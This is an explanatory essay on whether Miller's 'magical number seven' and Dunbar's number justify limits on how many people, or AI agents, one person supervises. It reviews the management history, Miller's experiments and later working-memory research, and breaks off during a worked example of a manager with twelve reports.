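# Miller's Seven and Dunbar's Number as Justifications for Limits on How Many People or AI Agents One Person Supervises

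## Span limits and the two numbers cited for them

Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor, with nobody in between. A department head with five team leaders, each of whom has ten staff, has a span of five, not fifty-five. A span limit is a rule or recommendation that caps this number. In *Span of Control*, a US Army War College paper, Rogers (1972) found that classical writers on management usually set the limit between three and eight.

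People who defend a span limit today often cite one of two figures from research on the mind, neither of which came from a study of managers. The first is "seven, plus or minus two", from a 1956 paper by the American psychologist George Miller. People who cite it generally take it as the size of working memory, the amount of information a person can hold ready for use over a few seconds. The second is 150, or Dunbar's number, after the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who claims that a person can maintain about 150 stable social relationships and that brain size sets this limit.

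The question of span limits now also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools, with limited human input. One person can start several agents and leave them running, and then has to decide how many is too many. For both people and agents, a span limit is meant to contain supervisory load, which is the time and attention that supervising takes. This includes assigning work, answering questions, checking, correcting and deciding.

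### What a narrow span costs, and a wide one

A narrower span requires more supervisors and more layers of management. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, give the example of an organisation with 600 production workers. If each supervisor has four direct reports, the organisation needs 202 supervisors in five layers of 150, 38, 10, 3 and 1. With five direct reports each, it needs 150 supervisors in four layers.

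The number of supervisors is roughly the number of workers divided by one less than the span. With 600 workers, a span of four requires about 200 supervisors and a span of five about 150, which saves about fifty salaries. Going from fifteen to sixteen saves two or three. Because the savings shrink quickly as spans widen, the exact value of a span limit matters most in the range where people cite Miller. An organisation of this size that sets its limit at seven rather than five needs about fifty fewer managers.

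Layers of management have drawbacks besides the salaries they add. Rogers lists the usual arguments for a flat structure: messages pass through fewer people and lose less on the way, and supervisors with many subordinates have to delegate, which trains the subordinates.

A wide span, on the other hand, strains the supervisor's attention. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton told of a politician who temporarily took over munitions work, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself, held up everybody's work and nearly died of overwork. Lyndall Urwick, probably the most persistent defender of span limits, thought the subordinates suffered too. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, quotes him as saying that nothing "rots morale more quickly" than poor communication and indecision, and that too wide a span produces both.

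Narrow spans and few layers are both sensible aims, but they conflict. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, complained that proverbs almost always come in contradictory pairs, so people can find one to justify whatever they have already decided. He was criticizing the management principles of his day, including span of control, and Meier and Bohte think his attack is one reason so little research on span of control followed.

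Researchers had used "span of control" in so many senses that Ouchi and Dowling (1974), in *Defining the Span of Control*, thought the term had become a poor way for scholars to communicate. They wanted it to measure the closeness of contact between a superior and his subordinates. The average span in their data varied greatly with the working definition they used, and the definition also affected how strongly span correlated with other features of an organisation.

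Meier and Bohte measured spans in Texas school districts as ratios, such as the number of school-level administrators divided by the number of central-office administrators above them. In one district that ratio was 0.2, meaning five central-office administrators for every one in a school. This is a valid ratio, but it can't be the number of people one administrator supervises.

An ordinary headcount has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose two managers each have eight direct reports. One talks to all eight every day and reviews their work, while the other only approves their holidays. Both have a span of eight, but their supervisory loads are very different. A limit on headcount is at best a proxy for a limit on load, and how good a proxy it is depends on how much contact the manager has with each person.

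### The limit is older than Miller's seven

Hamilton is generally credited with first bringing span of control to public attention, in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921). He wrote that the average human brain works best when it handles "three to six other brains". His reasons concern the length of the working day, although the claim sounds psychological. He argued that a man who divides his work between two experienced heads of branches will not have enough to do, that three will keep him fairly busy, and that six "will give most bosses a ten-hour day".

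Hamilton also had what he called a by-law, that a group can be larger when each member has less responsibility. He wanted groups of three near the top of an organisation and groups of six near the bottom. Rogers traces these ideas to military history and Hamilton's own experience.

Businessmen were saying similar things at the time. In 1922 the management writer H. P. Kendall described a dinner at which the president of General Electric said that eight or nine people reported to him, that this was too many, and that he was reorganising to reduce the number to four or five.

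V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, wanted a theory to support this practical experience. He published one in 1933, and *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted it. Graicunas called the theoretical evidence for a limit "overwhelming" and first cited what psychologists then called "the span of attention". He wrote that only in very exceptional cases can a person hear more than six digits read out and repeat them accurately after a brief interval. (This is close to what psychologists now call memory span, the longest list a person can repeat in order straight after hearing or seeing it.) He then added, "The same holds good of other intellectual activities." His argument from digits to subordinates depends entirely on that claim, but he offered no evidence for it.

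This argument predates Miller's paper by 23 years and has nearly all the parts of the modern one: a small number from a memory test, a claim that the number holds for mental work in general, and a limit on subordinates as the conclusion.

Graicunas's argument is also inconsistent. He counted the relationships a supervisor must keep in mind as up to six with two subordinates, 44 with four and 100 with five. A span of attention of six would therefore be full at two subordinates, yet he set the maximum at five and "most probably, only four". Citing a span of six digits makes the argument look scientific, but his limit does not follow from it.

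Graicunas then relaxed the limit for subordinates whose work does not interlock. A general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct reports, one over the maximum. Graicunas excused this because three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. The exception is reasonable, but a six-item memory cannot be the reason for it, since six subordinates are six items whether or not they work together.

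Luther Gulick, who edited the 1937 volume with Urwick, was much more cautious in his own chapter. He wrote that the question of how many subordinates a director can supervise had not had enough scientific study "to furnish a final answer". He thought that people who set the limit at three, five, eight or twelve had paid too little attention to how varied the work is, how stable the organisation is, and whether everyone works in the same building.

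Urwick turned Graicunas's theory into the rule that became standard: no superior can directly supervise more than five, "or at the most, six subordinates whose work interlocks". Like Graicunas, he appealed to a limited span of attention, and he doubted that anyone could keep track of the group relations that come with more than five subordinates. When he restated the case in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1956, he mentioned that he had helped Graicunas formulate the 1933 paper, so the two men should not count as independent sources.

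Miller's paper appeared that same year, when the span limit was already at least 35 years old. People began citing his seven in support of the limit only afterwards.

That does not make the limit wrong, since a rule can be correct before anyone can explain it. But the rough agreement between the old rule and Miller's number is weaker support than it looks, because nobody derived a span limit from Miller's result and then checked whether managers followed it. The numbers also match only loosely. Hamilton's range was three to six, Graicunas preferred four and Urwick allowed up to six, whereas Miller's seven plus or minus two runs from five to nine.

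### How seven and 150 entered the argument

Software designers adopted the management rule and Miller's number together. Yourdon and Constantine's textbook on planning large computer programs, *Structured Design* (1978), treats a program as a hierarchy of modules, which are named pieces of code that call one another. A module's span of control is the number of modules directly under it. The book compares a module with 139 immediate subordinates to a company president who has too many subordinates, faces too many decisions and too much data, and will make mistakes.

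They cite Miller for the size of the limit. They write that people can keep track of only about seven things at a time and that errors rise steeply above that number, whether the things are "people to be managed", variables to remember or subroutine calls to understand.

In a later chapter they write that a manager's job usually becomes too complex with more than 7±2 immediate subordinates, and they refer back to their earlier comparison with management. In that comparison they wrote only "too many", without a number.

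The limit also came to apply to a different person's mind when it moved from management to software design. A manager with nine direct reports is at risk of overload, but when a module has nine modules under it, the person at risk is the programmer who has to read the code, because the module at the top has no working memory. Yourdon and Constantine, writing in 1978, do say that their analogy works only if nobody carries it too far, and they suggest imagining an organisation "staffed by emotionless robots".

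They advise a second look at any module whose span is above ten, or only one or two, and they call such checks "heuristics, not religious rules". Some course material leaves out this caution. Brady, in *Structured Design*, a page of college course notes, gives students a limit of about seven subcomponents, reasoning that humans can "do or remember simultaneously" seven plus or minus two things.

The same habit appears in writing about human managers. In *How Many Direct Reports*, the software company Happily.ai, which sells a product for managers, cites Miller's 7±2 and claims that the constraint "extends beyond information processing to relationship management". It then cites psychologist Nelson Cowan's lower figure of 4±1, describes it as a limit on "complex, meaningful relationships", and arrives at a base of four or five direct reports.

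The company describes each direct report as a complex system, with motivations, project contexts, interpersonal dynamics and performance patterns. If that is right, one subordinate takes up at least four of Miller's seven slots, which leaves no room for a second. The recommended number also varies with the job, from three to five people for a new manager to as many as fifteen in a call centre or on an assembly line. A manager's memory capacity does not change with the job, so something other than memory must determine these figures.

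Dunbar's number is used in the same way. In a management blog post, *Dunbar's Number, Span of Control and Lean Organization Design*, Jon Miller (not the psychologist) mentions that people can keep seven things in memory, then gives 150 as a possible maximum for an effective organisation. From that figure he builds a structure of 156 people, with one area manager, five group leaders, 25 team leaders and 125 team members.

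The total is near 150, but the spans of five come from the post's rule of thumb that a team leader can support five to eight people, not from Dunbar's number. Spans of twelve would also give a total near 150, since one manager, twelve team leaders and 144 team members make 157. Dunbar's number, if it is right, may help determine how large a factory should be, but not how to divide its people among supervisors. Jon Miller himself says the theory needs more rigorous testing and warns against applying formulas too strictly.

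In the third example, a writer at the business site Faster Than Normal credits Urwick with a maximum of five to seven direct reports, on the reasoning that a manager can hold that many people's contexts, priorities and needs "in working memory". Urwick's limit was five or six, and it applied only to subordinates whose work interlocks. The writer raises the upper figure to seven, Miller's number, and omits the condition.

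Repetition of this kind can be mistaken for a research finding. *More Direct Reports Make Life Easier*, a 2012 article on the *Harvard Business Review*'s website, argues for wider spans but still says that most studies over time settled on a "magic number" of between five and seven. But when Meier and Bohte reviewed the literature, they found that there were essentially no empirical studies of span of control when Simon wrote in 1946, and that nearly all the work after him was descriptive.

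### The argument in four steps

Few of these writers set the argument out in full. It goes from a fact about the mind to a number of subordinates, and to get there it needs four steps:

1. People have a mental capacity of some fixed size, N. For Miller's number, N is about seven items in working memory. For Dunbar's, it is about 150 stable relationships.
2. Each subordinate takes up one unit of that capacity.
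3. The supervisor needs all of the units at the same time.
4. Nothing gets round the limit, including grouping subordinates together, keeping notes, or dealing with people in turn.

If all four hold, a supervisor's span of control cannot exceed N. If any one fails, N might still correctly describe a limit of the mind, but it no longer limits the span.

Most of the citations are for the first step. The second is usually just asserted, as when Yourdon and Constantine put people and subroutine calls in the same list. Graicunas at least saw that he needed the third, and wrote that the relationships around a supervisor press on him "constantly, and often simultaneously". He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with an ordinary working day, in which a manager mostly talks to one person and then to another. The fourth step is rarely discussed, although managers' use of notebooks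 is some evidence against it.

The arguments from seven and from 150 are weak at different steps. Seven gives a span limit of about the right size, but the second and third steps are doubtful, because it is far from obvious that a person is one item or that a manager must hold all the items in mind within the same few seconds. Those steps look more natural with 150, since a subordinate plausibly is one relationship and people do maintain many relationships at once for years. But the resulting span limit is 150, which none of these writers recommends. Anyone who cites Dunbar for a small limit has to get the small number from somewhere else, as Jon Miller did with his fives.

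A span limit could still be right even if the whole four-step argument failed. Hamilton's version doesn't depend on any of the steps, because his boss with six heads of branches runs out of hours in the day and would do so just as fast with a perfect memory.

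## What Miller's "seven, plus or minus two" measured

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), first given as a talk in April 1955, reviews experiments, most of them by other people. Participants named simple stimuli such as tones, counted dots that flashed on a screen, or repeated lists. The results were near seven each time. Later readers mostly remember the lists. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller’s magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*, quotes an email in which Miller called the work on tones "the first half of the article that people forget".

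### Naming one tone at a time

Absolute judgment means identifying a stimulus without comparing it to another. The psychologist Pollack tested it by numbering a set of tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. He played one tone at a time, the listener answered with a number, and Pollack then gave the correct one. Listeners never confused the tones in sets of two or three, and rarely did in sets of four. They made frequent mistakes with five or more tones, and many with fourteen.

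Miller wanted to compare this with results for taste and sight, so he needed a measure that did not depend on units like cycles per second or grams of salt. He used the bit, which is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Each doubling of the number of alternatives adds one bit, so four alternatives take two bits, eight take three, and N take log₂ N.

Bits also measure how much a listener's answers reveal about which tone was played. If a listener never makes a mistake with four tones, each answer conveys the full two bits. Identifying one of fourteen tones takes 3.8 bits, but Pollack's listeners made so many mistakes that their answers conveyed only about 2.5. Two to the power of 2.5 is a little under six, so a listener can sort tones into about six classes without error, however many tones are in the set. With fourteen tones, an answer narrows the tone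 down to two or three candidates.

Miller called this ceiling the listener's channel capacity. The curve levels off there and doesn't fall. Listeners made more mistakes with fourteen tones than with six, but their answers still carried about 2.5 bits. Yourdon and Constantine cited Miller for the claim that errors rise steeply above seven things, and the case for a span limit depends on a claim like that. But in Pollack's data, listeners already confused tones often when there were five, and there is no abrupt change at seven.

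Changing the tones has little effect on the limit. When Pollack varied the range of frequencies by a factor of about twenty, the amount of information his listeners transmitted barely changed. Someone who can identify five high tones in one set and five low tones in another still can't identify all ten when the two sets are combined.

The limit varies from person to person, and practice can raise it. Some musicians with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 pitches, and Miller admitted that he could not explain this. *The Legend of the Magical Number Seven*, by Cowan, Morey and Chen, describes a later experiment in which people learned, after long practice, to label well over seven line lengths.

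Other researchers had run similar tests on other senses. These are some of the results that Miller collected:

| What people judged | Bits per judgment | Categories without error (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line, in the hardest version | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 8 or 9 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.2 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |

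The mean over all the attributes Miller had figures for was 2.6 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6. He converted the mean to about 6.5 categories, although two to the power of 2.6 is closer to six. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 4 to 10 categories, and the full range is 3 to 15.

Miller thought three to fifteen was a remarkably narrow range for such different senses, and it may be, but it is too wide to give a useful rule for team size. It is also much wider than the "plus or minus two" in his title. Cowan and colleagues explain that the phrase was meant as a joke, because a magical number isn't supposed to have a margin of error.

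### Why people can tell more than seven faces apart

Miller himself asked why people who recognise several hundred faces and several thousand words fail to tell seven tones apart. He attributed this to the laboratory stimuli, which vary in only one respect. Pollack's tones differed only in pitch, whereas faces differ in many ways at once.

People convey more information when they judge two features of a stimulus instead of one, but less than the sum of what they convey when judging each separately. They can judge the position of a point along a line to about 3.25 bits. Locating a dot in a square requires judging both its horizontal and vertical position, which would give 6.5 bits if each judgment were as good as before. Klemmer and Frick measured 4.6 bits, enough for about 24 positions. Similarly, listeners who judged both pitch and loudness conveyed 3.1 bits, while the separate figures add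 up to 4.8.

Pollack and Ficks went furthest. They varied tones in six respects: frequency, intensity, rate of interruption, the fraction of the time the sound was on, total duration and the place it came from. Each respect had five settings, so there were 5⁶, or 15,625, possible tones. Listeners rated every tone on all six, and their answers passed on 7.2 bits, which corresponds to about 150 categories. (This 150 has nothing to do with Dunbar's.)

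The 7.2 bits average out to 1.2 bits for each of the six aspects of the tone, slightly more than a yes-or-no answer can convey. A listener who judges pitch alone conveys 2.5 bits. Listeners who judged all six aspects therefore conveyed more in total but judged each one less precisely. Miller described this as making "relatively crude judgments of several things simultaneously" and suggested that evolution may have favoured animals that know a little about many things in their surroundings.

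The first half of the paper is therefore close to irrelevant to supervision. Subordinates differ in face, voice, job and history, so a manager with a dozen of them can easily tell them apart. If absolute judgment did set the span of control, the limit would be enormous, since Miller guessed that the everyday limit on absolute judgment is in the thousands, if it exists at all.

### Repeating a list

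Memory span, the measure behind Graicunas's six digits, is about seven items for many kinds of material. Absolute judgment also came out near seven, so Miller at first suspected that one limit explained both and worked out what that would predict.

A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, because there are ten to choose from, so the seven or so digits people can repeat carry about 23 bits. If the real limit were 23 bits, people should be able to repeat 23 binary digits (zeros and ones), which carry one bit each. They should manage only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, which carry about ten bits each.

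Hayes ran the experiment with binary digits, decimal digits, letters, letters mixed with digits, and 1,000 one-syllable words. People heard the lists at one item per second and had as long as they liked to answer. They could repeat about nine binary digits and about five words. Nine binary digits contain nine bits and five words contain about fifty, so the information people retained varied more than fivefold, while the number of items varied less than twofold. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and got essentially the same result.

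Miller concluded that the amount of information, in bits, limits absolute judgment, while the number of items limits memory span, almost regardless of how much information each item contains. He called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of smaller elements that memory treats as one unit because the group is already familiar, as a word is to someone who speaks the language. Pinker (2013), in the obituary *George A. Miller (1920–2012)*, credits the paper's greatest impact to the finding that memory span stays similar whether the items are binary digits or words, and Cowan thinks the idea of chunks may be more important than the number seven.

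Miller acknowledged that the definition of a chunk is loose. Hayes's five words contained about fifteen phonemes, the separate sounds of speech, so one could just as well report a memory span of fifteen. Miller had no independent way to show that people were recalling words, though it seems obvious that they were. Almost sixty years later, *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) still treated the measurement as unsettled.

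Anyone who uses Miller's seven to justify a span limit has to say what counts as one item, and in Miller's account that depends on what the supervisor has already learned.

### How to remember forty digits

If memory holds a fixed number of chunks, a person can remember more by making each chunk bigger. Miller called this recoding and illustrated it with a demonstration by Sidney Smith. A person can split a row of eighteen binary digits, about twice as many as most people can repeat, into pairs and rename 00 as 0, 01 as 1, 10 as 2 and 11 as 3. Nine digits then stand for the original eighteen.

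Groups of three work the same way. There are eight possible groups, renamed 0 to 7. The first digit counts for four, the second for two and the third for one, so 101 becomes 4 + 0 + 1, or 5. The eighteen digits become six, which most people can repeat easily.

| Grouping | The eighteen digits | New names | Units to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101000100111001110 | | 18 |
| Twos | 10 10 00 10 01 11 00 11 10 | 2 2 0 2 1 3 0 3 2 | 9 |
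| Threes | 101 000 100 111 001 110 | 5 0 4 7 1 6 | 6 |
| Fours | 1010 0010 0111 0011 10 | 10 2 7 3 | 4, and two digits left over |
| Fives | 10100 01001 11001 110 | 20 9 25 | 3, and three digits left over |

Smith tried this on twenty people. Without any scheme, they could repeat nine binary digits or seven octal digits (the digits 0 to 7). He taught each scheme to five of them, who studied it for five or ten minutes until they said they understood it. Everybody improved, but by less than expected. Someone who can repeat seven octal digits should be able to repeat 21 binary digits after recoding them in groups of three. They fell short probably because beginners lose part of the next group while working out the new name for the current one.

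So Smith practised the recoding himself until it was nearly automatic. His memory was already unusually good, since he could repeat twelve octal digits. He could repeat 24 binary digits when he recoded them in groups of two, 36 in groups of three, and about 40 in groups of four or five. Forty digits in groups of five make only eight chunks, so he was holding more digits in each chunk rather than more chunks.

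Others have taken the method further. Cowan and colleagues describe an athlete whom Anders Ericsson and his colleagues trained for a year, until he could repeat about 80 digits. He knew many running times by heart, so he could hear a string such as 3.98 as a time for the mile, and he later learned to combine these groups into larger ones. The skill did not carry over to other material, and his memory for letters and words stayed at about seven.

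All of this makes the paper a poor defense of a span limit, because that argument needs a limit people can't get around, and Miller was mostly interested in ways around it. Even for absolute judgment, the stricter of the two limits, he listed three: comparing stimuli instead of naming them in isolation, using stimuli that differ in more respects, or making several judgments in a row. He called recoding an "extremely powerful weapon" for increasing the amount of information people can deal with, and he thought people use it constantly, for example when they put a story into their own words to remember it. On the web page *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, the information design writer Tufte (2003) calls such strategies the deep point of Miller's paper.

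### Miller's own warnings

The remaining seven came from Mount Holyoke College, where researchers flashed random patterns of one to more than 200 dots on a screen for a fifth of a second and asked people how many there were. People made no errors up to five or six dots, and above about seven they had to estimate. Psychologists had once called this limit "the span of attention", the phrase Graicunas used for repeating digits.

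Miller did not think the limit on dots was the same as the limit on tones, though he found the idea tempting. He guessed that people's estimates of the number of dots conveyed more than four bits of information, enough for 20 or 30 categories, far more than they manage with pitch.

Miller was firmer about memory, calling it "a fundamental mistake" to think that one process underlies judgment, attention and memory. He considered the assumption very natural and had made it himself before Hayes's results came in. At the end of the paper he listed the psychological sevens alongside the seven seas, the seven deadly sins and the seven days of the week. He left open whether something profound lay behind them all, but suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

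Miller combined these experiments in one paper because he needed enough material for an hour-long talk. According to *The Miller's Tale*, an Association for Psychological Science profile based partly on an interview with him, he was working on two unrelated projects, one on judgment and one on memory, when he was invited to speak. He declined, but the organiser pressed him, so he looked for something the projects had in common. He found only that both involved the number seven, more or less, and thought "maybe I can fake it". Cowan and colleagues add that he included the research on counting dots to make the theme seem legitimate.

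Cowan suspects the similar limits on these tasks may be less of a coincidence than Miller supposed. In absolute judgment, the last few tones affect how a person hears the present one, as if the person were remembering a short list. People who can take in more dots at a glance also tend to remember more objects from a picture. So the tasks may well share a mechanism.

This doesn't support a limit of seven, however, because Cowan's limit is three or four items. Later estimates of working memory have mostly been between three and five chunks, although *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) still compared a model with four units against one with seven. Miller told Cowan that he had known even in 1954 of a memory task on which people manage only about four items, but that he was "stuck with 7 because of the absolute judgment results".

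### The billboard laws

In July 1998 Mark Halpern, an editor in a technical writing group, wrote to Miller for help. His director had ruled that no list in the group's documentation should have more than seven items, or perhaps nine. Halpern believed the rule came from a misreading of the 1956 paper and wanted a quotation he could use against it. Miller's reply is mostly about billboards. Tufte reproduces both letters.

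Miller wrote that landscape architects had used his paper as a basis for local laws restricting the number of items on a billboard, and that the big motel chains had paid for the campaign. Everybody already knew that a chain offered hot water, colour television and free breakfasts, but a small family motel had to list these things on its signs, so the laws were driving small motels out of business.

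The billboard industry hired a man to travel from town to town and rebut the claim that more than seven items of information could cause accidents. When his wife, a psychologist, got tired of his absences and asked what the trouble was, he blamed "some damn Harvard professor". She told him she didn't think Miller's paper made that claim. He looked Miller up and told him the story. Miller was shocked and wrote a long letter to correct the claim, which the industry's monthly journal published.

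All this comes from Miller's memory, more than twenty years after the event, and he no longer had a copy of the letter or the name of the journal. He mentioned the episode again to Cowan in 2000. A movement of this kind also existed at about that time. Ewald (2000), in *Street Graphics and the Law*, describes a model code for street signs, which he based on what people can read from a moving car. The American Society of Landscape Architects Foundation helped to publish the code in 1971. Ewald doesn't mention Miller or a limit of seven, so it is only a guess that this was the campaign Miller remembered.

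Miller told Halpern that seven is a limit on telling apart stimuli that vary in one dimension, such as pitch or loudness, and also a limit on immediate recall. He wrote that neither limit has anything to do with a person's capacity to understand printed text. He agreed with Halpern that nothing in the paper would justify asking Moses to discard any of the Ten Commandments.

Supervising is even less like Miller's experiments than reading a billboard is. A driver passing a sign gets one brief look, as the people in the experiments did, but a supervisor can look again, write things down, ask questions, or leave a problem until later.

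The experiments in the paper also did not resemble supervision. Participants judged tones and the saltiness of water, and repeated lists of unrelated items. None of them assigned work, answered a subordinate's question, checked a result or made a decision for someone else. To test a span limit, a researcher would have to vary the number of direct reports and measure something managers care about, such as how long reports wait for a decision or how many of their mistakes get through. Miller did neither, because he was not writing about managers.

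## Whether working-memory capacity limits the number of people one can supervise

Newer research on working memory suits the argument for a span limit better than Miller's 1956 paper does, because the researchers were looking for a fixed capacity. They found one smaller than seven.

### How seven became four

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that adults hold three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six. People can still repeat about seven digits, but Cowan thinks they do it by using tricks to supplement a smaller capacity.

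One trick is rehearsal, or repeating items silently. Someone who hears eight digits might rehearse five and pay attention to the other three. Rehearsal soon takes hardly any attention, as long as the rehearsed part can be said in about two seconds or less. Another trick is grouping, which Miller called chunking, as when an American reads the letters FBICBSIBMIRS as FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

Researchers block rehearsal by having participants repeat an irrelevant word while the list plays. Grouping is harder to block, but researchers can show a large array of items too briefly for anyone to combine them, or use the same few items in a new order on every trial, so that participants run out of ways to make a list memorable. The items also have to be familiar and unrelated. Cowan left out experiments with nonsense words, because one such word may take up several chunks, and experiments with dots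 in familiar patterns, because several dots may form only one.

With these precautions, quite different tasks produce similar results. People become markedly slower or less accurate beyond about four items. When they spend six minutes naming members of a category, such as fruits, they name them in bursts of about four.

One common test uses coloured squares. The participant sees N squares for a fraction of a second, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to say whether one of them has changed colour. Someone who remembers k of the squares knows the answer if the question is about one of those, and otherwise guesses. If H is the share of changes the participant notices and C is the share of unchanged squares correctly called unchanged, then k = N × (H + C − 1). For example, someone who sees six squares, notices 80% of the changes and gets 70% of the unchanged squares right has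 a k of 6 × (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 3. Young adults usually average between three and four, although Morra and colleagues list several experiments with averages of about five and one paper with nearly six.

A span limit derived from working memory would now be about four, which requires about twice as many supervisors as a span of seven. The limit would also have to vary between managers, since some people can hold two chunks in working memory and others six.

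### What the limit applies to

Psychologists still disagree about whether four is right, and about whether the limit is a number of items at all.

Morra and colleagues investigated why some research groups consistently measure a working-memory capacity of four and others six or seven. Their participants learned to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as red or square. They then saw figures combining two to eight of these features and pressed all the matching keys. Average capacity was one unit higher on this task than on the squares task with a brief display. Morra and colleagues think both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it in the squares task for the operation they are carrying out. By that reasoning, a manager comparing workloads would have to hold the comparison in mind too, leaving room for even fewer people.

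They also showed the squares for five seconds instead of about a tenth of a second, and the estimated capacity went up, which they attribute to recoding or chunking. A manager usually has much more help than a few extra seconds to look.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when people exceed the limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2024) describes two theories. In the "slots" theory, people hold about four items precisely and lose the rest. In the "resource" theory, people can hold any number of items, but each added item makes the others less precise. If the resource theory is right, working memory provides no number at which to set a span limit, because a manager with more subordinates in mind would just have a vaguer picture of each.

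Working-memory capacity also depends on the material. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, cite capacities of around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. They tested a popular explanation, that people can hold as many items as they can mentally run through in a fixed fraction of a second. They found no evidence that this is a general law, but problems with measuring speed kept them from a firm conclusion. To derive a supervision limit from this literature, one would need to know how capacity for subordinates compares with capacity for these materials.

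Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit is on links between items. His participants remembered word lists of different lengths and then had to produce one randomly chosen word. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong word was usually another from the same list and very rarely one that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which went where. A manager with this problem would remember all the people and their difficulties, but mix up whose supplier is late and whose budget has run out. That seems a realistic mistake, and a two-column list of people and their difficulties would prevent it.

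Small chunks may not free any working-memory capacity, at least when they are newly learned. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, taught people pairs or triples of words and then tested them on lists that contained some of these groups. If chunking frees capacity, people should also remember the other words in the list better. The results for triples fit this prediction, but the results for pairs suggest that knowing a pair only helps people reconstruct it from a faded memory.

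The most recent account, *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026), borrows the idea of a pointer from computer science, where it means an address that tells a program where to find some data. On this view, working memory holds three or four pointers, and the contents stay in long-term memory. A familiar group needs one pointer while a person merely keeps it in mind, but when the person unpacks it to use what is inside, each item needs its own. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan also think researchers have paid too little attention to whether the number of items and the number of groups may both limit memory. They note that most of the evidence for three or four comes from tests with a single type of material, such as colours, whereas people ordinarily deal with several types together.

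### Is a subordinate one chunk?

The argument for a span limit depends on each subordinate taking up one unit of capacity. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker associations to the other chunks in use at the time. A subordinate the manager has known for years fits this definition well, since the name brings up the face, the job and the current project together.

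But the definition of a chunk also fits groups of people. Cowan's example is that someone can think of four spices as four chunks, but salt and pepper count as one because people associate them so strongly. A manager can likewise think of the three people who run the night shift as one chunk, "the night shift". Urwick's limit applied to subordinates whose work interlocks, and people who work together closely are the easiest to group. If a limit on chunks were the reason for his rule, he should have allowed more of these subordinates.

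One person can also take up several chunks. To decide whether a subordinate can take on another project, a manager has to consider the subordinate's current deadline, her progress, and whether she has done this kind of work before. In Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan's terms, the manager has unpacked the chunk that represents her, and its parts now need three pointers. A new manager has few associations to work with, so even a subordinate's name and job title may be two separate chunks.

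The number of chunks a subordinate takes up depends on what the manager is doing. It may be a third of a chunk when he is listing teams, one when he is working out who will be in on Friday, and all four available chunks when he is dealing with one subordinate's problem, so a limit of four chunks does not convert into any particular number of people.

### Why four chunks go a long way

The argument also holds only if people cannot overcome the limit. Chess players are the standard counterexample, because they can remember a position after seeing it for a few seconds. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson tested four masters, four club players and four novices. Each saw a position with about 25 pieces for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory. With positions from real games, the masters got 70% of the pieces right, the club players 45% and the novices 17%. With the pieces shuffled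 at random, the masters got 22% right and the novices 14%.

On a computer display, chess players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks on average, and Gobet and Clarkson conclude that even Cowan's four may be too high. But the masters' largest chunks averaged about fifteen pieces. (On a physical board the chunks were smaller and more numerous, probably because a hand can hold only four or five pieces.) The masters could hold no more chunks in memory than other people, but years of study had taught them larger patterns.

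The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts use long-term memory for tasks that other people have to do in working memory, and called this long-term working memory. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) explains that they meant a set of skills, not a separate memory store. Experts pick out the information that will matter later, link it to things they already know, and arrange cues that they can reproduce when they need the information. *An observation of skilled memory in waitresses* (Stevens, 1993) applied an earlier version of this idea to people at work.

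The best evidence is that experts' memories survive distraction. If chess players kept a position in working memory by rehearsing it, an unrelated task should erase it. But most interruptions did not harm their reasoning about the position, and long, demanding ones had small effects. Interruptions do hinder managers, but mostly by taking up their time.

Delaney also describes the theory's weaknesses. It is stated in words, without a computer model, so its predictions are sometimes vague. Gobet prefers a rival called template theory, in which experts have stored large patterns with empty slots that they can fill quickly. The skills are also narrow and slow to learn. Ericsson and a colleague taught a woman with no chess experience to memorise positions in 50 hours, but this did not help her play the game. By analogy, a manager who has memorised a list of everyone's projects may still not know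 enough to make decisions about them.

None of these studies tested managers. Still, under both theories, a person who knows a subject well can work with far more information than four unrelated items, and a manager who has worked with the same people for two years knows them well.

Managers also write things down. Cowan gives what he calls a trivial example, in which people recall more digits after learning to store some of them on their fingers. He treats this as contamination and excludes such procedures from his estimate, along with any experiment in which the display stays in view while people answer. These exclusions are right for measuring capacity, but they mean that the estimate of four applies to people with no notes and nothing to look at, whereas a manager at a desk has notes and other things to look at.

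### One manager, twelve people, one week

The argument's last premise is that a supervisor must keep all subordinates in mind at the same time. A manager with twelve direct reports might meet each of them for half an hour a week, three a day from Monday to Thursday. If each report has about five matters in progress, the manager supervises sixty matters, fifteen times a working-memory limit of four chunks.

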